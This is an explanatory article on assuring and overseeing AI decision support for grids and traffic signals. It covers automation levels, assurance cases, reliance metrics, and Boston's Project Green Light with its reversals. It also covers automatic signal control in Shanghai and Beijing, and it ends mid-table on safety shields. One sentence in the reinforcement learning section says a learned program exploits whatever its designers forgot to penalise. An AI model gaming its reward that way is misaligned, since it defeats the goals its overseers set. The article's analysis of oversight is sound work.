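# AI decision support for city traffic, power grids and emergency services: assurance, trust and human oversight

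## What these systems are and what it means to assure and oversee them

Power, water, transport and emergency response are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure endangers many people. The operators who run them, such as grid controllers, traffic engineers and emergency dispatchers, have long used computers to display measurements and run calculations. Some newer software has learned its behaviour from data and suggests signal timings, changes to the routing of power, or what emergency a caller is probably reporting. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes, while other software makes the decision itself. Two fields of research are relevant to whether either kind is safe: formal methods, which use mathematics to prove things about programs and machines, and human-computer interaction, which studies how people use programs in practice.

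### Who decides

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that helps human controllers run a power grid. If a forecast shows a transmission line exceeding its limit that afternoon, for example, the assistant can propose a switching action that would send some of the current another way. One component compares the live grid with its limits and checks for line outages. A learned program then proposes actions and projects how each would affect the grid. The controller confirms one, and the resulting state goes back to the monitoring component. The designers originally trained the program to control the grid by itself and later added the human confirmation step, so the same program can either advise a person or control the grid itself.

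The forecast could reach this controller under four arrangements. The software may only inform the controller that the line will overload at four o'clock. It may recommend opening a particular switch. It may act unless vetoed, opening the switch after two minutes if the controller doesn't object. Or it may act alone, and the controller reads about it in the log. A useful test is what happens when the controller is busy with something else and does nothing. If the software only informs or recommends, nothing changes on the grid, but if it acts unless vetoed, silence counts as consent and the action goes ahead.

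In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces in an adapted form. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it ignores the human altogether. At levels in between, it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, or allows the human "a restricted time to veto". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), and software can take over much of one stage and little of another. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control, when a designer can aim for a lot of both. The objection is fair, since a lift is fully automatic and still has a stop button, though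 the button only gives control to somebody who knows when to press it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), from a project that included the Dutch and French grid companies TenneT and RTE, describes three ways to divide work between people and AI. In the first, AI assists and the person carries out every action. In the second, joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, so each must be able to track what the other is doing. In the third, full AI control, the person directs simple automatic functions without looking inside them. A system in this third mode must be able to fall back to lower automation after a fault so that people can intervene in detail. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argues for leaving operators in control and building up their expertise, because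 operators who only supervise automation have less control and gain less expertise.

Whether a later correction counts as control depends on the service. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, does not class an automated credit decision as outside human control if someone can override it afterwards. A bank can reconsider a loan a week later, but two conflicting green lights can cause a crash before anyone corrects them.

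### Learned models, and three meanings of "hybrid"

Machine learning, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) defines it, uses algorithms that learn from data to make predictions or decisions without explicit programming. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency; operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes.)

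A neural network is a learned model made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results and a constant b, giving w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. In a common design, the unit outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. None of the weights is a rule that an engineer could inspect, which is a large part of why these models are hard to check.

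Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. A grid program might lose points for each overloaded line. It will also exploit whatever its designers forgot to penalise. Since no utility wants trial and error on a live network, the trials usually happen in simulation, where another program calculates how the system would develop from a given starting state.

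A digital twin goes further than a simulation. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives the consensus definition as a virtual representation of a physical system that can make predictions and be updated with data from that system. The paper's own twin represents upper airspace over England and was built for Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It replays historical radar data, recorded every six seconds, and predicts where aircraft will go next. The team was still developing the connection to live data. It is worth checking how recent the data are in any system called a digital twin.

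The word "hybrid" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because three groups of researchers use it for different things.

In some accounts, these systems consist of people working with AI. For example, Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a "human-machine hybrid intelligence" framework for grid dispatch, in which operators, AI and a digital twin learn from one another and tasks move between them.

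Others mean a learned model combined with physical laws, explicit knowledge or logical rules, which is hybrid AI. Project Bluebird's model of aircraft performance, for example, combines learning from data with the physics of flight. Rules can also be applied after the learned model produces its output. In *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026) reviewed 90 studies and could classify the design of 48. In 18 of those, a layer of decision logic scores the learned model's output against rules, constraints or optimisation checks and turns it into recommendations. Another 21 have simpler designs, of which seven stop at a prediction, seven at an explanation, and seven at a way for users to send corrections back.

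In formal methods, a hybrid system is one with both continuous and discrete behaviour, with or without AI. At a road junction, traffic flows continuously while the lights switch between phases. On a power grid, voltage varies continuously while circuit breakers are either open or closed. A proof about such a system has to account for both kinds of behaviour together.

From here on, "hybrid AI" means learned models combined with physics or rules, as in Singapore's research programme. We use "hybrid system" only in its formal-methods sense, which applies to junctions and grids whatever software controls them. We use no special term for people working with AI.

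### Grounds for confidence

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The international assurance standard, quoted in a presentation by NCC Group (2026), adds that assurance is by definition about a claim. A statement that software is assured must therefore specify what it is assured to do and where. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a general top-level claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes throughout its life, within its defined scope and without unacceptable risks.

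An assurance case is the document that supports such a claim. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Nuclear, defence and car engineers have relied on safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). For the grid assistant, a claim might be that no plan on the screen would overload another line. The argument is that a simulator checks every plan before the controller sees it. The evidence is the record of those checks, plus tests of the simulator against measurements from the real grid. The argument also assumes that the simulator has the grid's current layout, and a good case states this assumption so that critics can challenge it.

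Keane and colleagues are building a case for a narrow claim, that the airspace twin has enough accuracy and fidelity "for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely its output matches recorded data; fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything in it breaks a physical law. The case covers controlled airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, so it mostly excludes drones and helicopters. It also leaves out safety, because the twin is used for training and development and does not direct real aircraft. So far, the case sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet; they do not say that the twin has passed.

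Evidence comes from testing, formal verification and run-time monitoring, and each leaves a gap.

Testing means running the system on chosen cases. Suppose engineers try n independent cases that resemble real service and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in a thousand. An assistant that gives advice every fifteen minutes does so about 35,000 times a year, so these tests can't rule out about 35 bad recommendations a year. Even this bound is valid only if the test cases resemble real service.

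Formal verification proves that a model of a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. Researchers have done this for neural networks that set the output of power plants. The proof covers only the model and the stated property, so the grid can still fail despite a valid proof if the model has a power line's rating wrong or if nobody specified the property that mattered. The same mathematics can also describe how people and machines divide work. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) treats each level of automation as the set of actions open to the software, which lets designers compare levels within one formal model.

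Run-time monitoring checks the system while it works. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note from the US standards agency NIST, give the example of plant-monitoring software that engineers watch for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". Monitoring complements proof here because the proof holds inside the verified region and the monitor detects when current inputs have left it. The system must then alert a person, return to a fallback state (a simple, safe mode), or rely on a shield, a component that blocks or replaces an unsafe action. A monitor cannot show in advance that no fault will occur, and its alarm is too late if it sounds after a power line has tripped.

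*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces share a weakness or hold under different conditions. For example, if engineers train the grid assistant in a simulator, test it in that simulator and verify it against the simulator's equations, one mistake in the simulator undermines all three results.

### Trust, and what people do with advice

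Even strong assurance gives little indication of how a controller will treat the next recommendation. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the review on which much of this research builds, argues that trust guides people when automation is too complex to understand completely. Trustworthiness belongs to the system. Lipps and Sinthungu's *On the Establishment of Trust* defines it as properties that engineers can specify and evaluate regardless of what anyone believes about them. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A controller can distrust a tool and follow it anyway, because procedure requires it or there is no time to do otherwise.

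The best-known error is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or miss what it omits, without adequate checking. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can overlook safety information that the AI missed and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it fail, even if it does better than they do overall.

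Vendors and agencies like to report how often staff accept a tool's advice. The invented figures below show why readers can conclude very little from that number. Two controllers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Right advice, rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (over-reliance) | 0 | 10 |
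| Wrong advice, rejected | 10 | 0 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **90%** | **90%** |

Controller A made no mistakes in judging the advice. Controller B made twenty, including accepting all ten bad recommendations. A third controller who accepted every recommendation would score 100% and would also have accepted all ten bad ones.

There is a further problem, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take up in their review of 22 experiments. When a person accepts right advice, the advice may have changed nothing, because the person had already reached the same answer. Newer measures therefore look only at cases where the two started out in disagreement and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

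- relative AI reliance = cases where a person who began wrong switched to right advice ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = cases where a person who began right held out against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

Both require a record of what the person would have done without the advice. In experiments, researchers can get this by asking people for one answer before they see the advice and another after. It can't be recovered from a control-room log that contains only the recommendation and the final action.

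The experiments are also limited in what they show about control rooms, because Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and about seven used a simulated AI. Their findings on remedies are still suggestive. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they rely on the advice, improved reliance. Explanations based on examples or highlighted features had no clear effect, and several studies have linked explanations to more over-reliance.

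Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop a system. Lipps and Sinthungu point out that oversight may be mostly symbolic where people have little authority or support to intervene. Laws can require that someone be able to step in, but only data on behaviour can show whether that person will notice one bad recommendation among ninety good ones.

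### Why infrastructure is a harder case

A failure in a power grid or traffic signal network can affect a whole city at once, including its hospitals and pumping stations, whereas most software fails one user at a time. People also cannot opt out of these systems, even briefly.

Failures also spread. When an overloaded line disconnects, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect in turn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that line congestion can grow into a large blackout in this way. A recommendation that looks sensible for one line can therefore be bad for the network as a whole.

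Data from years of ordinary operation contain few near-collapses, perhaps none, though these are the events that matter most. Learned models can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Ordinary conditions also change, and CISA lists model drift, the loss of accuracy as new data come to differ from the training data, among the risks for operators. Sheh and Stanley therefore ask for deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation (getting worse gradually and visibly under stress) and fail-safe operation, which office software can do without.

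Operators may have very little time to review a recommendation, though this varies more than the term "real-time AI" suggests. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that air traffic planners, who can balance flights and staff up to seven days ahead, have ample time for review. Grid companies also anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. A controller with an hour can run a second simulation and call a colleague before deciding whether to reject the advice, but one with thirty seconds during a cascading failure can do little more than accept or ignore it.

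## Signal timings suggested by Google and approved by city engineers

Project Green Light is a free Google service that suggests small changes to traffic light timings, which city engineers accept or reject. Google began piloting it in 2021, according to *Directing Traffic* in Communications of the ACM, and about 20 cities now take part. It is a useful first case because a former Boston official has published how often approved changes failed.

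A traffic signal repeats a cycle, perhaps 90 seconds long, that is divided into phases. Northbound and southbound traffic might go first, then the left turns, then the cross street. The split is each phase's share of the cycle. The offset is the time between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start at the next. With a good offset, a group of cars that leaves one green light reaches the next while it is green. Many signals run on fixed plans that change only at set hours of the day. *An Empirical Study of Time of Day Breakpoints in Traffic Light Plans* (Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice. Other signals have detectors under the road. Adaptive systems, which use live sensor data to adjust several junctions together, run only 4 to 5% of US signals, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, and the common ones cost tens of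 thousands of dollars per junction to install.

### From phone movements to a few seconds of green

Google starts with anonymised movement data from phones running Google Maps. Where cars repeatedly slow and stop at the same place, its software infers that there is a traffic signal and estimates the signal's timing plan. Google Research's *Green Light* lists what the software tries to work out, including the cycle length, the order and length of the green phases, any coordination with neighbouring signals, and whether detectors alter the timing.

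The software has to combine journeys from many phones over many days to infer a traffic light plan from the pattern of stops and starts. This is difficult because plans often start at an arbitrary time each day, so 8:15 on Tuesday and 8:15 on Wednesday can fall at different points in the cycle. *Estimating Daily Start Times of Periodic Traffic Light Plans from Traffic Trajectories* (Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate each day's start time. In Boston, Google collects four to six weeks of data at a junction before it suggests anything, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association.

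Google then models the traffic and looks for a timing that would reduce stops or delay. The engineer gets a notification and opens a dashboard showing the proposal, which might move five seconds from one phase to another. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) describes how engineers kept one light around Atlantic Avenue green for seven seconds longer and a nearby one for three. If the engineer accepts, city staff enter the new timing with their own tools, which can take as little as five minutes. Google compares traffic before and after the change and recommends either keeping the new timing or going back to the old one. This comparison arrives after two weeks according to Google Research, or after a month according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association.

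Green Light has no direct link to the signal controllers. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that this let the city start within weeks, whereas a fully integrated system would have taken months or years. An error in Google's model or an intruder in the dashboard also cannot change a light unless an engineer approves the change. The lack of a direct link may also affect whether EU law treats such advice as high-risk. If the engineer does not act on a suggestion, the lights keep their existing timing. Once a new timing is in the controller, it stays there until somebody reverses it, even if it makes traffic worse.

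### Boston's reversals

Franklin-Hodge reports that since 2024 Boston has implemented Green Light's recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 junctions with signals. Delay at the modified junctions fell by 13% on average, and by 27% at several busy ones in the Back Bay neighbourhood. But the city reversed the changes at about a third of the modified junctions, because they brought no improvement or made things worse. That means engineers changed at least 225 junctions and kept the changes at roughly 150, or one in six of the city's junctions with signals. Seattle, which tested Green Light at five junctions, also undid a change that brought no net benefit.

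It is unclear which junctions the 13% covers. If it covers only the 150 that kept their new timings, the average lasting gain per junction changed is about 9%, because the other 75 went back to their old timings. If it covers all 225, the successful changes averaged more than 13%, and nearly 20% if the failed ones had no effect.

The city's own publicity was more positive. In May 2025, the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reported 114 retimed junctions, with an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops, but did not mention reversals.

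An engineer had approved each of the roughly 75 failed changes. Boston's engineers assessed recommendations for safety, feasibility and effectiveness, according to the City of Boston (2024), so they presumably expected these changes to work. One approved change in three failed, so reading a proposal on a dashboard is evidently a weak way to predict its effect on traffic.

I don't think this reflects badly on the engineers, because the effect of a retiming is hard to predict with or without AI. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Transitions in Traffic Light Plans*, by a Google team (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024), examined real changes to signal plans over 40 days in ten cities with more than 9,900 junctions in total, and found that many changes to the cycle length increased delay. Some of these changes may have been accidental, as the title indicates, so the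 study gives no clean failure rate for deliberate retiming, but it does suggest that Boston's failures are not unusual. Many cities would not have found out about such failures, because they lack the equipment to measure what a retiming did.

The Boston figures also don't include how many proposals engineers rejected at the start. Ten rejections would mean the first review filtered out very little, but with several hundred, it may have prevented far more bad changes than the later reversals did.

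Measuring a timing change and reversing it if it fails is itself a method of assurance. Engineers only have to show that the new timing reduces delay at one junction, and their evidence comes from the real street, so they do not have to trust a simulator. However, drivers at about 75 junctions put up with a useless or harmful timing for some weeks, which is tolerable when the harm is a longer wait.

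Waiting to see whether a new timing causes crashes would not be tolerable, and a short trial would probably miss them anyway. Suppose a junction has two injury crashes a year and a new timing doubles that to four. In the two weeks after the change, the expected number is 4 × 2/52, or about 0.15, and the chance of seeing no crash is e^(−0.15), about 86%. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a timing is safe before they change it, using their knowledge of the junction and fixed rules. Boston, for example, gives pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot crosswalk, however much traffic is waiting.

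### What engineers catch before the change

The first review is better at catching errors that an engineer can spot without a traffic forecast. Each recommendation page shows the phase sequence Google has inferred, which is sometimes wrong, especially at complex junctions where several roads meet. An engineer who has the real plan can check the inferred sequence against it. If Google has mistaken a turning phase for the main road's phase, its advice to shorten that phase by five seconds is worthless.

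A suggested timing can also improve car traffic but make the street worse overall. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a longer cycle at a busy junction near a train station. A longer cycle can help drivers because it means fewer phase changes per hour, and each change wastes a few seconds while the junction clears. But pedestrians wait longer. If they arrive at random and can start crossing during w seconds of a cycle of C seconds, their average wait is (C − w)² / 2C. With w at 20 seconds, lengthening the cycle from 90 to 120 seconds raises the average wait from 27 seconds to 42.

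Google's follow-up report is unlikely to detect problems for pedestrians, because it measures stops and traffic flow for drivers. It could recommend keeping a change that had made the junction worse for most of the people using it. The original advice also overlooks pedestrians, so an engineer has to consider them before making the change or wait for complaints.

Some of the proposals in Boston arose because a vehicle detector had failed or a signal plan was wrongly configured. An engineer who accepted such a proposal without asking why it had appeared would have adjusted the timing around a fault that the city should repair. The right response was to send a technician, which a count of accepted and rejected proposals would not show.

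Problems that extend beyond one or two junctions are harder to spot, because a report on one junction can show excellent results while traffic gets worse elsewhere. Green Light can coordinate adjacent signals, but it doesn't analyse a whole corridor or network. Google Research describes a method it has tried in Jakarta, which gives a pair of junctions the same cycle length and then picks the offset that minimises emissions and travel time. The method uses observed journeys and doesn't explicitly model queue spillback, where a line of waiting cars reaches back into the previous junction and blocks it. Franklin-Hodge warns that a change which helps one junction can move the queue to another with less room for it, and so reduce the number of cars that get through overall.

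Engineers in Manchester often ignored Green Light's recommendations. Transport for Greater Manchester told Scientific American that they had deliberately set many lights to favour buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential areas. In phone data, a long red light that protects a residential street looks much like a badly timed one. Reducing stops for cars was the wrong objective for those streets, so better data would not have fixed the problem. Yet an official from the same agency, quoted on Google's own page, praised Green Light for finding opportunities that engineers had not been able to see among the city's 2,400 signals. Engineers therefore seem to have relied on the tool appropriately, rejecting many of its recommendations but using it where its goal matched theirs.

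Google could in principle add buses and pedestrians to the objective, because an optimiser can minimise a weighted sum of delays to drivers, bus passengers and people on foot. But somebody must choose the weights, and a better optimiser cannot determine how many seconds drivers should wait to save a pedestrian one second. Franklin-Hodge argues that these are choices about values which transport officials should not hand over to software. A city could make the choice once, when it sets the weights, so that its engineers do not have to make it again at every junction. It would still need someone with local knowledge, such as which junctions are next to a school.

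### How good is the evidence?

Google's best-known figure for Green Light, a reduction in stops of "up to 30%", comes from *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023), which also gave a reduction in emissions of up to 10%. The service then covered 70 junctions in 12 cities. According to a footnote, Google made the estimates itself, using early data on traffic before and after changes it tested in 2022 and 2023, and the figures are averages from coordinated junctions. The emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as a single type of fuel-burning vehicle. People tend to drop these caveats when they repeat the figures. In 2024, for example, the City of Boston wrote that cities using Green Light had experienced a 10% average reduction in emissions, although Google had claimed only a potential for up to 10%.

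The early test junctions were also easy. A Google product manager told Scientific American that the company chose them to avoid complications such as intersecting bus and bike lanes, trolley cars and busy pedestrian crossings. A city can therefore learn little from the 30% figure about the junctions where engineers have most reason to object.

The gain from new timings depends partly on how good the old ones were. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a similar tool in Birmingham, Michigan, using data from General Motors vehicles, and cut time at junctions by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30%. Liu gives little weight to those figures because the town's lights ran on fixed plans from outdated traffic counts. Cities typically retime a signal only every three to five years, so almost any competent retiming might achieve much of the same gain. Boston carried out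 81 traditional retimings in the fiscal year of its May 2025 announcement but gave no delay figures for them that would allow a comparison.

Boston's evaluation was more independent than Google's early tests because the city brought in INRIX, a traffic analytics company, to assess the changes. However, the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* describes the evaluation as a joint effort with Google and the city's Traffic Management Center. INRIX's *How to Run a Defensible Before-and-After Signal Timing Study* recommends comparing equivalent periods and separating the effect of a change from normal daily variation.

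Even a careful before-and-after comparison can overstate the tool's benefit. Green Light identifies junctions that have been performing badly, and some of those would have improved anyway, for instance because nearby roadworks ended. The city then keeps the changes that look good after a few weeks, so improvements due to chance are more likely to be counted as successes. A stronger test would leave a random half of the junctions with approved recommendations unchanged for a month and compare the two groups. The published Boston results describe no such control group. They make it likely that the retimings reduced delay, but they don't show that Google's recommendations work better than ordinary retiming. The climate benefit is even more doubtful, since congestion causes only about 2% of US transport emissions and smoother traffic may encourage more driving.

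### Speed, staff and new cities

Engineers' review accounts for at most one week of a Green Light round in Boston, which takes six to eleven weeks in total. Collecting data takes four to six weeks, waiting for the regular Thursday staff review takes up to one, and measuring the results takes two to four. Automatic control is much faster. Software in Beijing's Haidian district generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adjusts the lights itself, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Removing the review in Boston would make the process only slightly faster, and the city would lose its check on phasing, pedestrians and policy.

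The demand on staff time is a more serious problem. Staff must change the timing by hand at about a third of Boston's monitored junctions, which have no connection to the control centre. The volume is low for now. Axios reports a few recommendations a week, and 114 junctions in the first fifteen months works out at fewer than two a week. But Google says it can analyse thousands of junctions at once, and an engineer who received fifty proposals a week would probably start skimming them. An INRIX manager told Communications of the ACM that some cities have already obtained grants to deal with "dashboard fatigue" among traffic engineers. It would be sensible to review simple junctions quickly, relying on the option to reverse changes, and to spend the time saved on junctions near stations, schools and bus routes.

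This process is too slow to respond to a crash or the end of a football match, however many staff a city has. Boston's control centre handles such events separately, making over 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month. On State Route 68 in California, software adjusts the signals within limits that Caltrans, the state transport department, helped to set, and staff monitor the software and change the limits as needed, according to TAMC, the county's transport agency.

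Vancouver joined Green Light on 17 July 2026, in a pilot that runs to the end of 2027. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), Google's advice is not binding, its software does not connect to the signals, and the city will not give it the existing timing plans. Withholding the plans protects information about infrastructure, but Google must then keep inferring them from phone data, so Vancouver's engineers should expect it to misread signal phases as it did in Boston.

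Vancouver pays nothing for the service. It held no competitive tender, on the grounds that the service depends on Google's own map data and closed models. The city can leave with 60 days' notice. Leaving should be easy, since any timings it has adopted will stay in its own controllers, but it would then have to pay for any follow-up measurements. When Scientific American asked whether Google might charge cities in future, the company's product manager declined to answer.

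Funding and staffing are now concerns for American transport agencies more generally. In June 2025, practitioners from 28 agencies met online for half a day to discuss how they were using AI and where else they might use it, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). (TSMO, transportation systems management and operations, is the day-to-day running of road networks.) A two-day follow-up in Sacramento in May 2026 brought together 20 agencies and national partner organisations. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026) found that the discussion had by then moved from whether to use AI to how to fund, contract for, govern and staff it. A city can postpone the funding question by using a free service that needs no hardware, but it must still employ engineers who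 know its junctions well enough to reject the service's suggestions.

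## Traffic signals set by software, and the safeguards beneath it

Boston's engineers approve each signal timing that Google suggests before it reaches a traffic light. In Shanghai and Beijing, software now changes the lights itself. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS have adjusted lights automatically for decades, but the Chinese systems also diagnose why a junction is congested and act on the diagnosis without waiting for an engineer. Safety then depends on the safeguards between the software and the lights.

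### From diagnosis to green light

Shanghai's traffic police developed their own system and run it inside the city's traffic management platform, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). When a junction is congested, the system collects traffic measurements and works out a likely cause. Xinmin Evening News (2026) describes a junction beside Changhai Hospital where cars queued on the road because the hospital's car park was full, while the north-south green light often went unused. The system proposed a tidal lane, whose direction changes with demand, so that the queue could use the spare road space. Average speed at the junction rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h, even though 19.1% more vehicles passed through.

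Around Wanhangdu Road, queues used to reach back into the previous junction. The lights there now release cars in batches timed to suit the next junction, according to Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). The police say that congestion alerts now arrive in 5 to 10 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes, and that new timing plans go out immediately instead of taking one or two weeks. A police technology official told Xinhua that the earlier version could only produce signal timings, while the current one also recommends changes to lanes. People presumably still have to make those changes, so the system controls the lights but only gives advice about lanes.

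Five programs share the work of managing traffic signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). They use navigation data, roadside video and road maps, which show, for example, how many cars are still waiting when a green light ends. A diagnosis program scans for more than 30 kinds of event, including congestion and spillback, and analyses their causes. An optimisation program writes a new timing plan, and a control program sends it to the lights. The other two programs handle coordination and evaluation. A full round of inspection takes 15 to 20 minutes and replaces staff who read reports one junction at a time.

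The Haidian district system depends more on cameras. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) reports that the system, made by the Beijing company ZKBRAIN, builds digital copies of the vehicles and pedestrians at a junction. When the junction is congested, the software lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds. Beijing Daily presents this as typical behaviour and does not say whether 15 seconds is a hard limit. A hard limit would be a useful safeguard because it would cap the extra wait one decision could impose on the other street.

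A veteran Shanghai officer told Xinhua that more than half the force used to spend the morning peak at congested spots, adjusting the lights by hand. Officers now spend more of that time on drivers who cut in, pedestrians who cross outside the markings and riders without helmets. That is probably a better use of their time, but it leaves fewer people at junctions who would notice a bad timing. Neither Xinhua nor Beijing Daily describes an approval step before a timing takes effect or explains how an officer would overrule that timing.

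### The reported gains

The January figures for Shanghai come from a police press conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). An outside navigation company supplied the underlying speeds.

| Place | Extent | Reported change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, January 2026 | 360 junctions | average speed up 12.9% | police, in Xinmin Evening News |
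| Shanghai, July 2026 | over 1,200 junctions | average speed up 4.1% | Xinhua |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | 15 road sections | average speed up 14.3% | Xinhua |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | 5 areas | average speed up 12% | Xinhua |
| Beijing, Haidian | 13 of 19 junctions | speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Beijing Daily |
| Beijing, Chaoyang | main junctions among 62 | delay down by over 15% on average | Beijing Daily |

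Shanghai's January speeds, 21.87 km/h before and 24.53 km/h after, give a rise of 12.2%, slightly below the published 12.9%. The drop in the gain to 4.1% by July matters more. If the first 360 junctions kept their gain, the 840 or so that joined later gained less than 1% on average. The two figures may not be comparable, because the July total might leave out junctions that belong to the road sections and areas. But the gain would also be likely to fall if the police began with the junctions that could improve most.

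As in Boston, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. At Changhai Hospital, the software's plan included a new lane arrangement, which might have helped even with the old signal timings. The Chaoyang system started in June and Beijing Daily reported its results in late August, so part of the comparison period fell in the school holidays, when traffic may have been lighter. But lighter traffic can't explain the result in the 20-junction area around the hospital, where speed rose by 13.2% while traffic grew by 14.9%.

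These cities could cheaply run a much better test than Boston could, because they can turn automatic software on one day and off the next, while Boston's staff often have to enter a timing by hand. If the police picked the days at random for two months, weather, holidays and roadworks would affect days with and without the software, and the difference in delay would be a fair estimate of the software's effect.

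Average vehicle speed would still be the wrong measure for some harms. If 1,000 drivers each save ten seconds and 20 drivers on a side street each lose three minutes, the average driver saves about six seconds. The figure also excludes pedestrians.

### The monitor in the signal cabinet

Whatever program chooses the timings, the controller must never give green to two streams of traffic whose paths cross. Mid-America Regional Council's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) describes the safeguard at American junctions, a separate piece of hardware called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It watches the signals that go to the lamps. If it detects an unsafe combination, it overrides the controller and puts every signal head into flashing mode. In Texas the flash should be red in all directions, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, so every driver has to stop before proceeding.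 The junction carries fewer cars in this fallback state, but nobody enters it relying on a green light.

The monitor can be this dependable because its task is so simple. It doesn't depend on traffic forecasts or on how the controller sets its timings. A technician can test all 120 possible pairs of signal channels in a 16-channel cabinet, but nobody could test every possible input to a neural network. Washington State's transport department (WSDOT) has a standard test for the monitor that comes with each cabinet.

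A monitor also catches faults unrelated to software. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, published by Justia, lists malfunctioning controllers, faulty load switches (which power the lamps), wiring mistakes and improper supply voltages among the causes of bad signals.

But the monitor does not react when a side street has been on red for four minutes, because that red conflicts with no other signal. It also does not react when a green causes spillback by sending cars into a road that is already full. It cannot detect that a camera has stopped counting cyclists, or that a timing favours the wrong street. It needs electricity, so it cannot help when a blackout leaves the signals dark. These documents all describe American equipment, and neither Xinhua nor Beijing Daily mentions the corresponding hardware in China.

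### Computing a shield

A shield can enforce rules about waits and queues if someone can state them precisely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute a shield. The designer needs a model of the junction and a rule but, unlike in formal verification of a neural network, does not need to look inside the controller.

In this example, east-west traffic at a junction has a green light and north-south traffic is waiting, which the rule allows for at most 60 seconds. Every 5 seconds the controller either extends the east-west green or ends it. Ending it starts a 5-second clearance period, in which all lights are yellow or red, and then north-south gets its green. For this rule, the model only has to record which direction has green and how long north-south has waited.

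The computation starts from the states that break the rule, here those in which a wait exceeds 60 seconds, and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state from which the controller can no longer guarantee keeping the rule, until there are none left to add. Könighofer and colleagues call these added states dangerous. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can always keep the rule if it chooses the right actions.

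| North-south has waited | If east-west green continues for 5 seconds | If the controller ends it now |
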